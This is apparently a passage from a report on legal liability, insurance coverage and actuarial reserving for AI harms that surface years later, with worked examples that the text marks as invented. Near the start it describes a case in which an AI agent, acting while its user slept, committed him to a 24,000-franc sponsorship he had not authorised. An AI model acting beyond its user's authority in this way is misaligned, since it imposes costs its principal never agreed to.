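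Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts use the interaction log to find the step at which an AI system departed from what its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A log can show exactly where such a case went wrong, but it would be far less useful when a person's skill faded over thousands of uses, none of which went wrong. Yao also notes that California no longer lets companies use an AI system's autonomy as a defence by itself. Victims must still prove that the system caused their harm.

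For many slow harms, the only evidence will be statistical. Suppose 5% of people would lose £10,000 without an AI service and 7% lose it with the service. Among 100,000 users, 7,000 lose the money, and the service caused 2,000 of those losses. The probability that it caused any particular loss is 2/7, or 29%. Courts normally require a probability above 50%, so if nothing distinguishes the 2,000 from the rest, all 7,000 users lose their cases and the provider pays nothing for the £20 million of harm its service caused.

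The same rule can make a company pay for more harm than it caused. If the AI raised the share to 11%, the probability that it caused any one person's harm would be 6/11, or 55%. All 11,000 people could then win, and the company would pay £110 million for £60 million of harm. The directive's lower standard of "likely" might help some claimants whose probability is below 50%, but courts have yet to decide how far below.

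### Compensation for a lost chance

Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by treating a lost chance as an injury in itself. Compensation is then

full damages × (chance without the mistake − chance with it).

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor failed to refer a patient, which delayed the patient's cancer treatment by about nine months and cut his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost the case because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Under the loss-of-chance formula, which awards damages in proportion to the chance lost, he would have received 17% of full damages, or £85,000 on a claim worth £500,000. Massachusetts accepted this approach for medical negligence in 2008, while Texas rejects it. English courts allow it for some financial losses, such as when a lawyer's mistake deprives a client of the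 chance of a better deal.

The best argument for proportional payment in AI cases is that the company's total payment matches the loss its AI caused. In the 7,000-user example, paying each user 2/7 of their loss would cost the company £20 million. However, 5,000 people would receive money for losses the AI did not cause, and the 2,000 real victims would get less than a third of what they lost. The method also requires a reliable estimate of how much the AI changed the risk. The Polish colonoscopy study, for example, measured how often doctors found adenomas, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a patient's chance of survival fell.

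### Dividing the bill by market share

Sometimes the victim can prove what kind of product caused the injury but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy many years earlier. About 200 companies had made DES, and the women could not identify which one had made the drug their mothers took. California's highest court allowed them to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

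Dividing liability by market share could help someone harmed by an AI tool whose records no longer exist, but AI models are much less alike than batches of the same drug. Suppose that tool A has 60% of the market and misses one cancer in 10,000 scans, while tool B has 40% and misses four in 10,000. Tool A accounts for only 27% of the missed cancers, but its maker would pay 60% of the damages. A court could weight the shares by error rate, but it would need the error rates of the versions in use at the time.

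In *Sindell*, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the drug the plaintiff's mother took. New York's highest court did not allow this in a similar case in 1989. California's rule seems better suited to AI, because it gives developers a reason to keep records of which version each customer used. But it would be unfair to a small developer that deleted its records to comply with data protection law.

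A compensation fund could pay victims without deciding which company was responsible. Tran considers pooled schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models for AI. The directive allows member states to set up funds for victims who cannot recover because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, but does not require them to. A fund would still need rules about which injuries qualify. It would also face the same 29% problem as a court for harms that also occur without AI.

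## Which insurance policy answers for a late claim

A victim who wins in court against a small company often has to collect the money from the company's liability insurer. Companies usually buy this insurance a year at a time, so by the time a late claim arrives, the company may have held a dozen policies from several insurers. Which insurer has to pay, if any, depends on the wording of those policies.

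### One claim, two kinds of policy

An occurrence policy pays for injury that happens during the policy period, no matter when the victim makes the claim. A claims-made policy pays for claims made during the policy period, usually only if the act that led to the claim happened after a stated retroactive date.

Suppose a building firm uses an AI model in 2026 to work out how much weight a balcony can bear. The balcony collapses in 2029 and injures a visitor, who sues in 2032. If the firm buys occurrence policies, the 2029 policy pays. The 2026 policy does not, because nobody was injured that year. If the firm buys claims-made policies, the 2032 policy pays, provided its retroactive date is early enough.

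Several ordinary events can leave the firm without cover. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| What changes | Occurrence policies | Claims-made policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2029 policy pays | 2032 policy pays |
| A new insurer takes over in 2031 and sets a retroactive date of January 2031 | 2029 policy pays | No cover |
| The firm closes at the end of 2030 | 2029 policy pays | No cover without an extended reporting period |
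| Insurers exclude AI from January 2031 | 2029 policy pays | No cover |
| Insurers exclude AI from January 2028 | No cover | No cover |
| The 2029 insurer fails before 2032 | Little or no cover | 2032 policy pays |

Switching from one kind of policy to the other can also leave a gap in coverage. If the firm switches from claims-made to occurrence policies in 2031, its last claims-made policy does not cover the claim, because the claim is made after that policy ends. Its first occurrence policy does not cover it either, because the injury happened before that policy began.

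An extended reporting period gives a company more time to report claims after a claims-made policy ends, but does not cover later injuries. The standard American general liability form includes 60 days free, or five years if the company tells the insurer about the accident within those 60 days. The company can also buy an unlimited extension. The free extension would help the building firm, which knows its balcony fell, but not a company that does not know its software injured someone.

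Many claims-made policies also let a company report a problem before anybody claims. Later claims about that problem then fall under the current policy. A company that searches its logs in 2028 and finds a faulty model could secure cover this way before its insurer adds an exclusion at the next renewal. If it doesn't report the fault, it may lose cover altogether, because insurers ask about known problems at renewal.

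In the United States, general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury and property damage, is mostly occurrence-based. Professional, cyber and directors' liability policies are mostly claims-made. Poor pension advice causes a financial loss, so it would normally fall under professional liability. The relevant policy is then the one in force when the saver complains, possibly thirty years after the advice.

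### When a gradual injury happens

Asbestos disease develops over decades, so when workers sued asbestos manufacturers, the manufacturers' occurrence insurers disagreed about which year's policy should pay. American federal appeals courts gave three different answers.

In *Insurance Company of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations* (1980), the court applied the policies in force while the worker was inhaling asbestos fibres, because the fibres begin to damage tissue soon after they enter the lungs. It divided the cost among the insurers according to how long each had covered the manufacturer during the exposure. In *Eagle-Picher v. Liberty Mutual* (1982), another court applied the policy in force when a doctor could first have diagnosed the disease. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a third court treated inhalation, hidden development and visible disease as one continuous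 injury, so every policy in force during that time applied. The manufacturer could choose one and demand full payment up to its limit.

The policies had similar wording, so the difference between the courts' decisions is easier to explain by their practice of reading ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Eagle-Picher had no such insurance before 1968, so an exposure rule would have left it to pay for many of the early years itself. Many state courts have since adopted some form of the continuous rule. In Britain, the Supreme Court decided in 2012 that employers' policies in force when workers inhaled asbestos covered mesothelioma, a cancer that appeared decades later.

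The choice of rule could matter a great deal for AI if insurers add exclusions while an injury is developing. Suppose heavy use of a companion chatbot from 2026 to 2029 contributes to an eating disorder that first becomes diagnosable in 2030. The victim wins $500,000 from the developer, whose occurrence policies exclude AI from January 2028 onward.

| Rule | Years that count | Years without the exclusion | Insurance pays |
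|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, cost divided by year | 2026–2029 | 2026, 2027 | $250,000 |
| Manifestation | 2030 | None | Nothing |
| Continuous, cost divided by year | 2026–2030 | 2026, 2027 | $200,000 |
| Continuous, any one policy pays in full | 2026–2030 | 2026, 2027 | $500,000 |

Where courts divide the cost by year, the developer normally pays for the excluded years. In an asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court made an exception for years when nobody would sell the cover. A developer could try the same argument, but it would be weaker if specialist AI insurance was on sale at the time.

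All this assumes the illness counts as bodily injury, which courts may dispute when the harm is psychological. A doctor's loss of skill would not count. The relevant injury is the patient's, and it happens only when the doctor makes a mistake.

### The end of silent AI cover

Most policies written before 2026 do not mention AI. If an AI system causes a kind of loss the policy covers, the insurer may have to pay even though it never considered AI when it set the price. Insurers call this silent AI cover. They had the same problem with hacking, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how they responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

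The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026, ISO made three AI exclusions available. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for insurance agents, lists the coverage each one removes.

| Form | Policy it modifies | Cover it removes |
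|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. All three exclusions are optional, and the two general liability forms work with both occurrence and claims-made policies.

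The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes chatbots and probably leaves out systems like MiDAS and Robodebt, which applied fixed rules. A colonoscopy system that marks growths on a screen is harder to classify, because an insurer could call each mark a response.

For the exclusion to apply, a claim also has to arise out of the AI, and minor use of AI may be enough. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. There was still no leading court decision on the wording in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

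Insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so lost records may help the policyholder here. If nobody can show in 2032 whether the 2026 balcony calculation came from an AI model or an engineer, the insurer may have to pay.

Some exclusions in other kinds of policy are much broader. The insurer W. R. Berkley has one for directors', professional and fiduciary liability that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". According to Insurance Journal, it also excludes claims over a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers can also narrow cover less visibly by changing definitions. Insurers make these changes separately, so a company with four policies may have none that covers a particular AI loss.

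### How many insurers use the exclusions

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain these exclusions, so the best available figures are counts of filings with state regulators, which insurers generally make before they use a new form. Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and says 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors.

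A later article, Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), uses the same 2,369 records, but its headline treats them as policies. One record could correspond to thousands of policies or to none, since an insurer may file a form and never use it. One insurer that files in every state could also account for dozens of records. The article does show that several large insurers (W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG) had filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

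The Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hold back, because businesses that use AI everywhere may not want a policy that excludes it. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers were by then urging clients to check their policies. It seems safe to conclude that many insurers can now exclude AI, but not that most American businesses have lost their cover.

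### What an exclusion leaves in place

An insurer that adds an exclusion to its 2027 policy cannot apply it to the 2026 policy. If the 2026 policy was occurrence-based, it still covers injuries that happened in 2026, even if the victims come forward in 2035. If that policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer can argue about what its wording means.

How much this helps depends on why the claim is late. If a chatbot's medical advice injured someone in 2026 and the victim learned the cause years later, the old policy still applies. If a flaw dates from 2026 but first does damage in 2029, the old policy doesn't cover it, because the damage happens in a year whose policy has the exclusion. If an illness builds up across both periods, coverage depends on the court's rule for gradual injury.

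Old claims-made policies offer far less protection than old occurrence policies. Once a claims-made policy ends and any reporting period runs out, only the current policy can cover a new claim, subject to any AI exclusion in it. A company should keep its old occurrence policies indefinitely and consider extended reporting before it accepts an AI exclusion in a claims-made policy.

Specialist AI insurance may not cover past use of AI. Testudo, a firm that sells cover for generative AI errors, uses a claims-made policy, according to Big I. If such a policy's retroactive date is the same as its start date, a company that buys it in 2027 has no cover for advice its chatbot gave in 2026. A business that replaces occurrence cover with a claims-made AI policy also risks being unable to renew the policy before the claims arrive.

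### Which AI risks insurers say they cover

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with a total of 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material such as product pages, filings and press reports. For 969 of them, there was no public position or the product was irrelevant to the threat.

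| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

These figures describe what insurers say in public, not which claims they have paid. If a product page named a threat, the researchers counted it as covered without seeing the contract, and they call the resulting share an upper bound. They counted exclusions more strictly, treating the ISO forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, although courts could apply the forms to many more. Fourteen of the 26 items are products or endorsements that insurers sell specifically to cover AI, so the 52.7% doesn't show how well ordinary policies cover an ordinary business.

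The AI risks that insurers expressly cover don't match the incidents reported. Seven products expressly cover model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, but a companion study found no cases of it among 3,054 documented incidents. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Insurers may still be right about drift, because incident databases tend to miss slow declines in accuracy.

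Eight products expressly cover data poisoning, which is one way to plant a backdoor. The coding does not separate occurrence cover from claims-made cover, so it does not show whether those policies would still pay if the backdoor stayed hidden for five years.

### The 90% estimate

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) state in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026, mainly in cyber, directors', general and technology liability policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the work, certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. The co-authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and the broker Aon.

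The report takes the figure from an Aon fact sheet and shows no calculation for it, though news coverage presented it as the report's own finding. The bibliography lists the fact sheet as accessed in December 2025, three months before the date the report gives for the estimate. It is also unclear what the 90% measures. Exposure could mean the most that insurers might have to pay, the losses they expect or the number of policies affected, and each would give a different percentage.

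The estimate could still be roughly right. Specialist AI policies are new and few, so older kinds of policy must cover nearly all insured AI risk. But the figure does not show how large the total exposure is, and 90% of a small exposure would not be alarming. A fall in the percentage would not necessarily be good news either, because exclusions reduce silent cover by leaving businesses uninsured.

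Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies. That may be true, but it is an argument for buying AI insurance and does not support the 90% figure. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report acknowledges the criticism and responds that existing policy wording already creates uncertainty for both sides. The spread of exclusions supports this more modest point, since insurers would have little reason to exclude a risk they were sure they did not cover.

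### One model, many claims

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. House fires in different towns are mostly independent, so an insurer with enough customers can predict its yearly total quite well. AI losses are less independent because so many customers rely on the same models. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers supply over 80% of the market for businesses that build on such models.

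Suppose that each of *n* policyholders has a probability *p* of making a claim in a given year, and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of the number of claims is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)).

The last factor also raised the number of colonoscopies needed when one doctor's examinations resembled each other. The table uses a 1% chance of a claim.

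| Policyholders | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 (31% of expected) | 22 (225%) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 223 (223%) |

If customers' losses are independent, an insurer's total losses become about three times more predictable when its business grows tenfold. Growth barely helps when those losses have a correlation of even 0.05, so the insurer needs much more capital for the same expected loss or has to limit how many customers rely on one model.

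When a fault takes years to find, it can also affect many policy years. Suppose that 200 companies use a faulty model and each causes $500,000 of injury a year from 2027 to 2031. The fault comes to light in 2032, and all the victims claim at once. One insurer covers all 200 companies, each with a limit of $1 million a year.

Under occurrence policies, each company is covered by five separate policies, and the insurer owes the full $500 million. Under claims-made policies, only the 2032 limits apply, so the insurer owes $200 million and the companies or their victims bear the other $300 million. An insurer worried about slow AI harm therefore has good reason to prefer claims-made policies.

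Many claims-made policies also treat related claims as a single claim made when the first one arrived. If one customer made a claim in 2028, all the later related claims could fall under the 2028 policy. That would help a company whose 2029 policy excluded AI, but the company would have only one year's limit for all the claims.

An insurer may pay nothing if claims don't count as related. Suppose a chatbot's error costs 1,000 customers $8,000 each, and the company must bear the first $10,000 of every claim. The insurer pays nothing if each customer's loss is a separate claim, but if the losses count as a single claim of $8 million, it pays everything above $10,000, up to the policy limit. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state in advance whether, for example, errors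 from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

They also recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, since no individual customer can control them. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined loss across many insurers' customers, so proposals to cover it involve mutuals, bonds and state backstops. But excluding model failures works only if someone can tell whether the developer or the customer's set-up was at fault. Trout and colleagues warn that this is often impossible without proper logs, and the logs may no longer exist by the time of a late claim.

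## Estimating unreported claims from past reporting patterns

An insurer that sold occurrence policies covering AI in 2026 may still be paying claims on them in the 2030s, but it has to estimate those claims now. Actuaries usually start from how quickly past claims were reported. If about a tenth of the claims from earlier deployment years were reported by the end of the first year, the claims reported by the same point for the newest year are probably about a tenth of its eventual total.

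In *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method*, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) name the chain ladder, Bornhuetter-Ferguson and generalised Cape Cod as the three most popular methods in the industry. All three need a few years of claims data. No insurer seems to have published such data for AI, so the example below uses invented figures.

### The chain ladder

A development triangle is a table of the claims reported so far, by deployment year and by age. Here is one as it might look at the end of 2026.

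| Deployment year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 2024 | 20 | 62 | 118 | |
| 2025 | 45 | 130 | | |
| 2026 | 90 | | | |

The counts are cumulative, so AI use in 2023 had led to 10 claims by the end of that year and 80 by the end of 2026. The last figures in the four rows add up to 418 claims. The empty cells are future counts, which the chain ladder estimates by assuming that claims from each deployment year will grow in the same proportions as claims from earlier years.

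*Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a standard actuarial textbook by Friedland, divides the work into seven steps. For a triangle this small, they reduce to four.

1. Calculate how much claims grew from each age to the next, using every deployment year that has both counts. From the first year to the second, the growth factor is (30 + 62 + 130) / (10 + 20 + 45) = 2.96. From the second to the third it is (60 + 118) / (30 + 62) = 1.93, and from the third to the fourth it is 80 / 60 = 1.33.
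2. Choose a tail factor, the multiplier for claims expected after the oldest age in the data. Here it is 1.25.
3. Multiply the factors that each deployment year still has ahead of it. For 2026, that is 2.96 × 1.93 × 1.33 × 1.25, or 9.54 before rounding the factors.
4. Multiply the latest count by the result to get the ultimate claims, then subtract the claims already reported to get the IBNR.

| Deployment year | Reported | Factor to ultimate | Ultimate claims | IBNR | Share reported |
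|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 2024 | 118 | 1.67 | 197 | 79 | 60% |
| 2025 | 130 | 3.22 | 419 | 289 | 31% |
| 2026 | 90 | 9.54 | 859 | 769 | 10% |
| All | 418 | | 1,575 | 1,157 | 27% |

The share of claims reported is 1 divided by the factor to ultimate. The insurer has seen about a quarter of the claims it should expect. Two-thirds of the IBNR comes from 2026, where the estimate multiplies each reported claim by more than nine.

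Choosing the factors takes judgment. The figures above are averages weighted by the number of claims, but an actuary might instead take a simple average, leave out the highest and lowest values, or use only the most recent years. Friedland notes that actuaries with the same data often select different factors, sometimes very different ones, and that more than one selection can be reasonable.

### Claims beyond the edge of the triangle

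The triangle cannot directly measure the tail factor, because no deployment year in it is more than four years old. A common approach is to fit a curve to the growth factors and extend it. In the example, claims grew by 196%, then 93%, then 33%, so each year's growth rate was on average about 41% of the one before. If the growth rate keeps falling at that pace, the later factors will be 1.14, 1.06, 1.02 and so on, which multiply to a tail factor of about 1.25.

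If each growth rate were instead 69% of the one before, the tail factor would be about 2. That would raise the IBNR from 1,157 to 2,102, because the tail factor multiplies the ultimate claims of every deployment year. Three growth factors are far too few to choose between these two curves.

Any such curve also relies on late claims following the pattern of early ones. Poor pension advice from 2023 may produce no claims until the 2050s, so the first four years of data would show no sign of it. The Horizon compensation scheme shows how large the tail can be, since claims grew at least sixfold after March 2021. With a tail factor of six, the IBNR in the example would be more than 7,000.

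Actuaries can also borrow a tail from a similar line of insurance with a longer history, but they have to decide which line is similar. At the end of 2007, according to figures in Friedland, American insurers estimated that IBNR made up 2% of the total cost of that year's damage to cars and 93% of the cost of that year's medical malpractice. Claims involving a diagnostic AI tool would plausibly resemble malpractice claims, but there is no obvious match for a companion chatbot or an AI agent that makes purchases.

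### Bornhuetter-Ferguson

A factor of 9.54 greatly magnifies small chance variations in the newest count. If only 60 claims had arrived in 2026 instead of 90, the chain ladder would have estimated the year's ultimate claims at 573 instead of 859. If none had arrived, it would have estimated zero, however many people had used the product.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR*, described a steadier approach in 1972. The actuary starts with a prior, an estimate of the year's ultimate claims that doesn't depend on the claims reported so far, and calculates

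IBNR = prior expected ultimate × share not yet reported.

The share not yet reported still comes from the chain ladder. For 2026 it is 1 − 1/9.54, or 89.5%. With a prior of 500 claims, the IBNR is 448 and the ultimate is 90 + 448 = 538. If the insurer had received 60 claims instead of 90, the ultimate would be 508, a drop of 30 compared with 286 under the chain ladder.

The result is a weighted average of the two estimates (10.5% × 859 + 89.5% × 500 = 538). As a deployment year gets older and the share reported rises, the weight moves from the prior to the actual claims.

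Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended their method for thin data, for unusual lines with a long tail, and for new lines of business. AI insurance fits all three. They thought it prudent for actuaries to use expected losses when in doubt, and to choose a high figure if those losses were hard to estimate.

This stability also makes the method slow to react when the risk really has changed. Friedland gives the example of a car insurer whose claims rise from 70% to 100% of premiums over several years, while customers report accidents as quickly as before. The true IBNR is $602,000. With the prior still at 70%, Bornhuetter-Ferguson gives $439,000, which is 27% too low. The chain ladder gives the correct figure because the reporting pattern has not changed.

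A compromise called the Benktander method runs the calculation twice, using the first result as the prior for the second. In Friedland's example it gives about $573,000, much closer to the truth. For the 2026 AI claims it gives 571. Repeating the calculation many more times would bring the answer back to the chain ladder's 859, so an actuary who repeats it is in effect trusting the newest claims more.

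### Cape Cod

Someone has to supply the prior of 500. The Cape Cod method, which the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann presented at a summer school in 1983, derives it from the triangle and a measure of exposure, normally premiums for insurers. *Cape Cod Technique*, a guide to the free software package chainladder-python, defines the expected claim ratio as reported claims divided by "used-up premium", which is premium multiplied by the share of claims that should have been reported by now.

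The number of users can replace premiums. Suppose the AI product had 1, 2, 4 and 6 million users in the four deployment years.

| Deployment year | Users (millions) | Share reported | Used-up exposure (millions) | Claims reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 80 |
| 2024 | 2 | 60% | 1.20 | 118 |
| 2025 | 4 | 31% | 1.24 | 130 |
| 2026 | 6 | 10% | 0.63 | 90 |
| All | 13 | | 3.87 | 418 |

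The claim rate is 418 / 3.87, or about 108 per million users. The prior for 2026 is therefore 6 × 108 = 648. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson formula gives an ultimate claim count of 90 + 89.5% × 648 = 670.

The three methods respond very differently to the newest count.

| Claims reported for 2026 | Chain ladder | Cape Cod | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, prior of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 859 | 670 | 538 |
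| 60 | 573 | 599 | 508 |
| 0 | 0 | 455 | 448 |

Cape Cod assumes that every deployment year has the same underlying claim rate, which is doubtful for AI because models change often. The generalised version relaxes this assumption by giving less weight to distant years. To estimate the rate for one deployment year, the actuary multiplies the weight of another year by λ (a number between 0 and 1) once for each year that separates them. With λ at 0.5, the estimate for 2026 is 724. Richman and Wüthrich point out that λ = 1 gives ordinary Cape Cod and λ = 0 gives the chain ladder. An insurer that believes a new model has made its old experience irrelevant would choose a low λ, but its estimate would then rely heavily on 90 claims.

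### Mack's standard error

For a long time the chain ladder produced a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, supplied one, under three assumptions. Expected claims at the next age are a fixed multiple of claims so far, deployment years are independent of one another, and the variance of next year's claims is proportional to claims so far. For one deployment year, the formula is

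(standard error)² = *U*² × Σ (σ² / *f*²) × (1/*C* + 1/*S*),

with one term in the sum for each step of growth still to come. *U* is the estimated ultimate, and *f* is the growth factor for the step. *C* is the year's own claims at the start of the step, estimated if necessary, and *S* is the total claims at that age in the older years used to calculate *f*. The scatter of past growth around its average is

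σ² = Σ [claims × (individual growth − *f*)²] / (number of years − 1).

The 1/*C* term comes from random variation in the claims still to come, which would remain even if the actuary knew the true growth factors. The 1/*S* term comes from error in estimating those factors, and it shrinks as older years supply more claims.

In the invented triangle, first-year claims grew by factors of 3.00, 3.10 and 2.89, which gives a σ² of 0.32. For the next step, σ² is 0.19. Only one deployment year has reached the last step, so there is no scatter from which to estimate σ², and extending the series by Mack's rule gives 0.11. For 2026, the three terms add up to 0.0028, whose square root is 5.3%. The chain ladder estimate for that year, leaving out the tail, is 687 claims by the end of the fourth year, so the standard error is about 36. For all deployment years together, the standard error is 52 on an estimate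 of 842 claims still to come by that age.

Those figures look far more precise than they should. Raising the tail factor from 1.25 to 2 adds 945 claims, 18 times the standard error. Mack later showed how to include a tail factor in the calculation, in *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, but somebody still has to judge how uncertain the tail is. The invented triangle is also smoother than real claims would be. If claims arrive independently, a count of 90 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and multiplying by a factor of 9.54 raises that standard deviation to about 91 ultimate claims.

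Real data can be much more erratic, as in one of Mack's examples, mortgage guarantee insurance, where first-year claims were a tiny part of the total. Claims grew by factors of 2.2 to 25 between the first and second years, and the chain ladder multiplied the newest year's claims by about 127. The standard error for that year was 133% of the estimated reserve. For all years together it was only 26%, because the newest year contributed little to the total. A fast-growing AI product's newest year is also its largest, so that year's error would affect the total much more.

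Mack warns that the formula does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will not resemble the past. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) rejects the common impression that the chain ladder assumes almost nothing, and includes tests for correlation between successive growth factors and for events that affect all claims in one calendar year, either of which would violate the method's assumptions.

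According to Richman and Wüthrich, none of the error formulas proposed for the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method is widely used in practice, partly because they require the statistical properties of a prior that usually comes from a business plan. Richman and Wüthrich's own formula covers generalised Cape Cod as an approximation.

### The same correction in epidemics

Health agencies have a similar problem during an outbreak, because reporting delays and testing backlogs always leave the latest case counts incomplete. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) describes the aim of "nowcasting" as inferring the final counts from these provisional ones. If an agency usually hears of 40% of a day's infections within three days, and has heard of 200 infections from three days ago, it estimates that there were 200 / 0.4 = 500 infections that day. The 40%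 corresponds to the share reported in the claims triangle.

Published work explicitly links the fields. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) treats the chain ladder as one nowcasting method among others, and describes how epidemiologists extended it for disease surveillance in Brazil, where reporting delays vary by region. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) applies nowcasting to data breaches that have happened but nobody has yet reported. It is probably the existing work closest to AI harm.

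Epidemiologists have far more data than AI insurers. A daily triangle has 5,050 cells after 100 days of an outbreak, while an annual triangle of AI claims has ten after four years. Health agencies also find out within weeks whether their estimates were right. Insurers could use monthly figures, but the slowest claims would still take years to arrive. Nowcasting is therefore a promising way to correct recent counts of incidents that surface quickly, such as deepfakes, but much less useful for skill loss or bad pension advice.

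### More claims, or costlier ones

When a triangle holds money instead of claim counts, the total for a deployment year can rise because new victims come forward or because known claims turn out to cost more than the insurer first thought. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Loss Reserving* separates unreported claims from claims that are "reported but not settled". Bornhuetter and Ferguson argued for including cost increases on known claims in IBNR, and many insurers' published figures do so. The invented triangle counts claims, so its IBNR of 1,157 counts only people who have not yet come forward.

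*Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) notes that claims with longer reporting delays are often larger on average and uses a method from Delong and Wüthrich that scales up the average cost according to the delay.

Suppose the insurer has set aside £10,000 for each known claim, but each will cost £13,000, and each unreported claim will cost 20% more than that, or £15,600.

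| Deployment year | Extra cost of known claims | Cost of unreported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80 × £3,000 = £240,000 | 20 × £15,600 = £312,000 |
| 2026 | 90 × £3,000 = £270,000 | 769 × £15,600 = £12.0 million |

Almost all of the missing money for 2026 is for claims that have not yet been reported, whereas more than 40% of the missing money for 2023 is for claims already on file. Better estimates by claims staff would correct the first column, which covers claims on file, while correcting the second, which covers unreported claims, requires a better estimate of the reporting lag.

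Mixing growth in the number of claims with growth in their estimated cost can mislead an actuary. In another of Friedland's car insurance examples, staff begin to estimate the cost of known claims more fully, so the reported total rises without any increase in accidents. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method projects further growth from the higher figures and puts IBNR at $458,000, when the true figure has fallen to $253,000. An actuary could catch the mistake with a separate triangle of claim counts, because the number of claims would not have changed.

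What an insurer has to estimate also depends on the type of policy. Once a claims-made policy and any reporting period have ended, the remaining uncertainty is largely about the cost of known claims. Actuaries often group claims under these policies by the year they were reported. An insurer with occurrence policies also has to estimate unreported claims.

### How AI breaks the pattern

All these methods except a pure prior assume that newer claims will arrive at the same pace as older ones, and their estimates can go wrong when that timing changes. Steady growth in the number of users does not break the assumption, because each deployment year has its own row. In the example, first-year claims roughly doubled every year, and the chain ladder still worked. The methods also work when a new model does twice as much harm, provided that victims notice the harm as quickly as before.

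| Change | Likely error in the chain ladder | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Use grows faster within the newest year than it did within earlier years | Too low | Group claims by month or quarter |
| Victims of a newer model take longer to notice its mistakes | Too low | Separate the model versions, or assume a slower pattern |
| Slow-surfacing uses, such as diagnosis, become a larger share of the total | Too low | Make a separate triangle for each use |
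| Publicity or a search of old logs brings claims forward | Too high | Take the surge out of the factors, or lean on a prior |
| A new law lets more victims claim late | Too low | Raise the later factors and the tail |
| A new deadline cuts off late claims | Too high | Lower the tail |

The growth problem arises because use is spread across a deployment year. If use is even through the year, the average use is six months old at the year's end, but if use grows tenfold during the year, the average is only 3.9 months. Suppose use was even through each earlier year but grew tenfold during 2026, and early claims build up in proportion to time. The 90 claims would then reflect about 65% of the usual waiting time, and the estimate for 2026 should be about 1,330 instead of 859. Once growth slows, the same error makes estimates too high.

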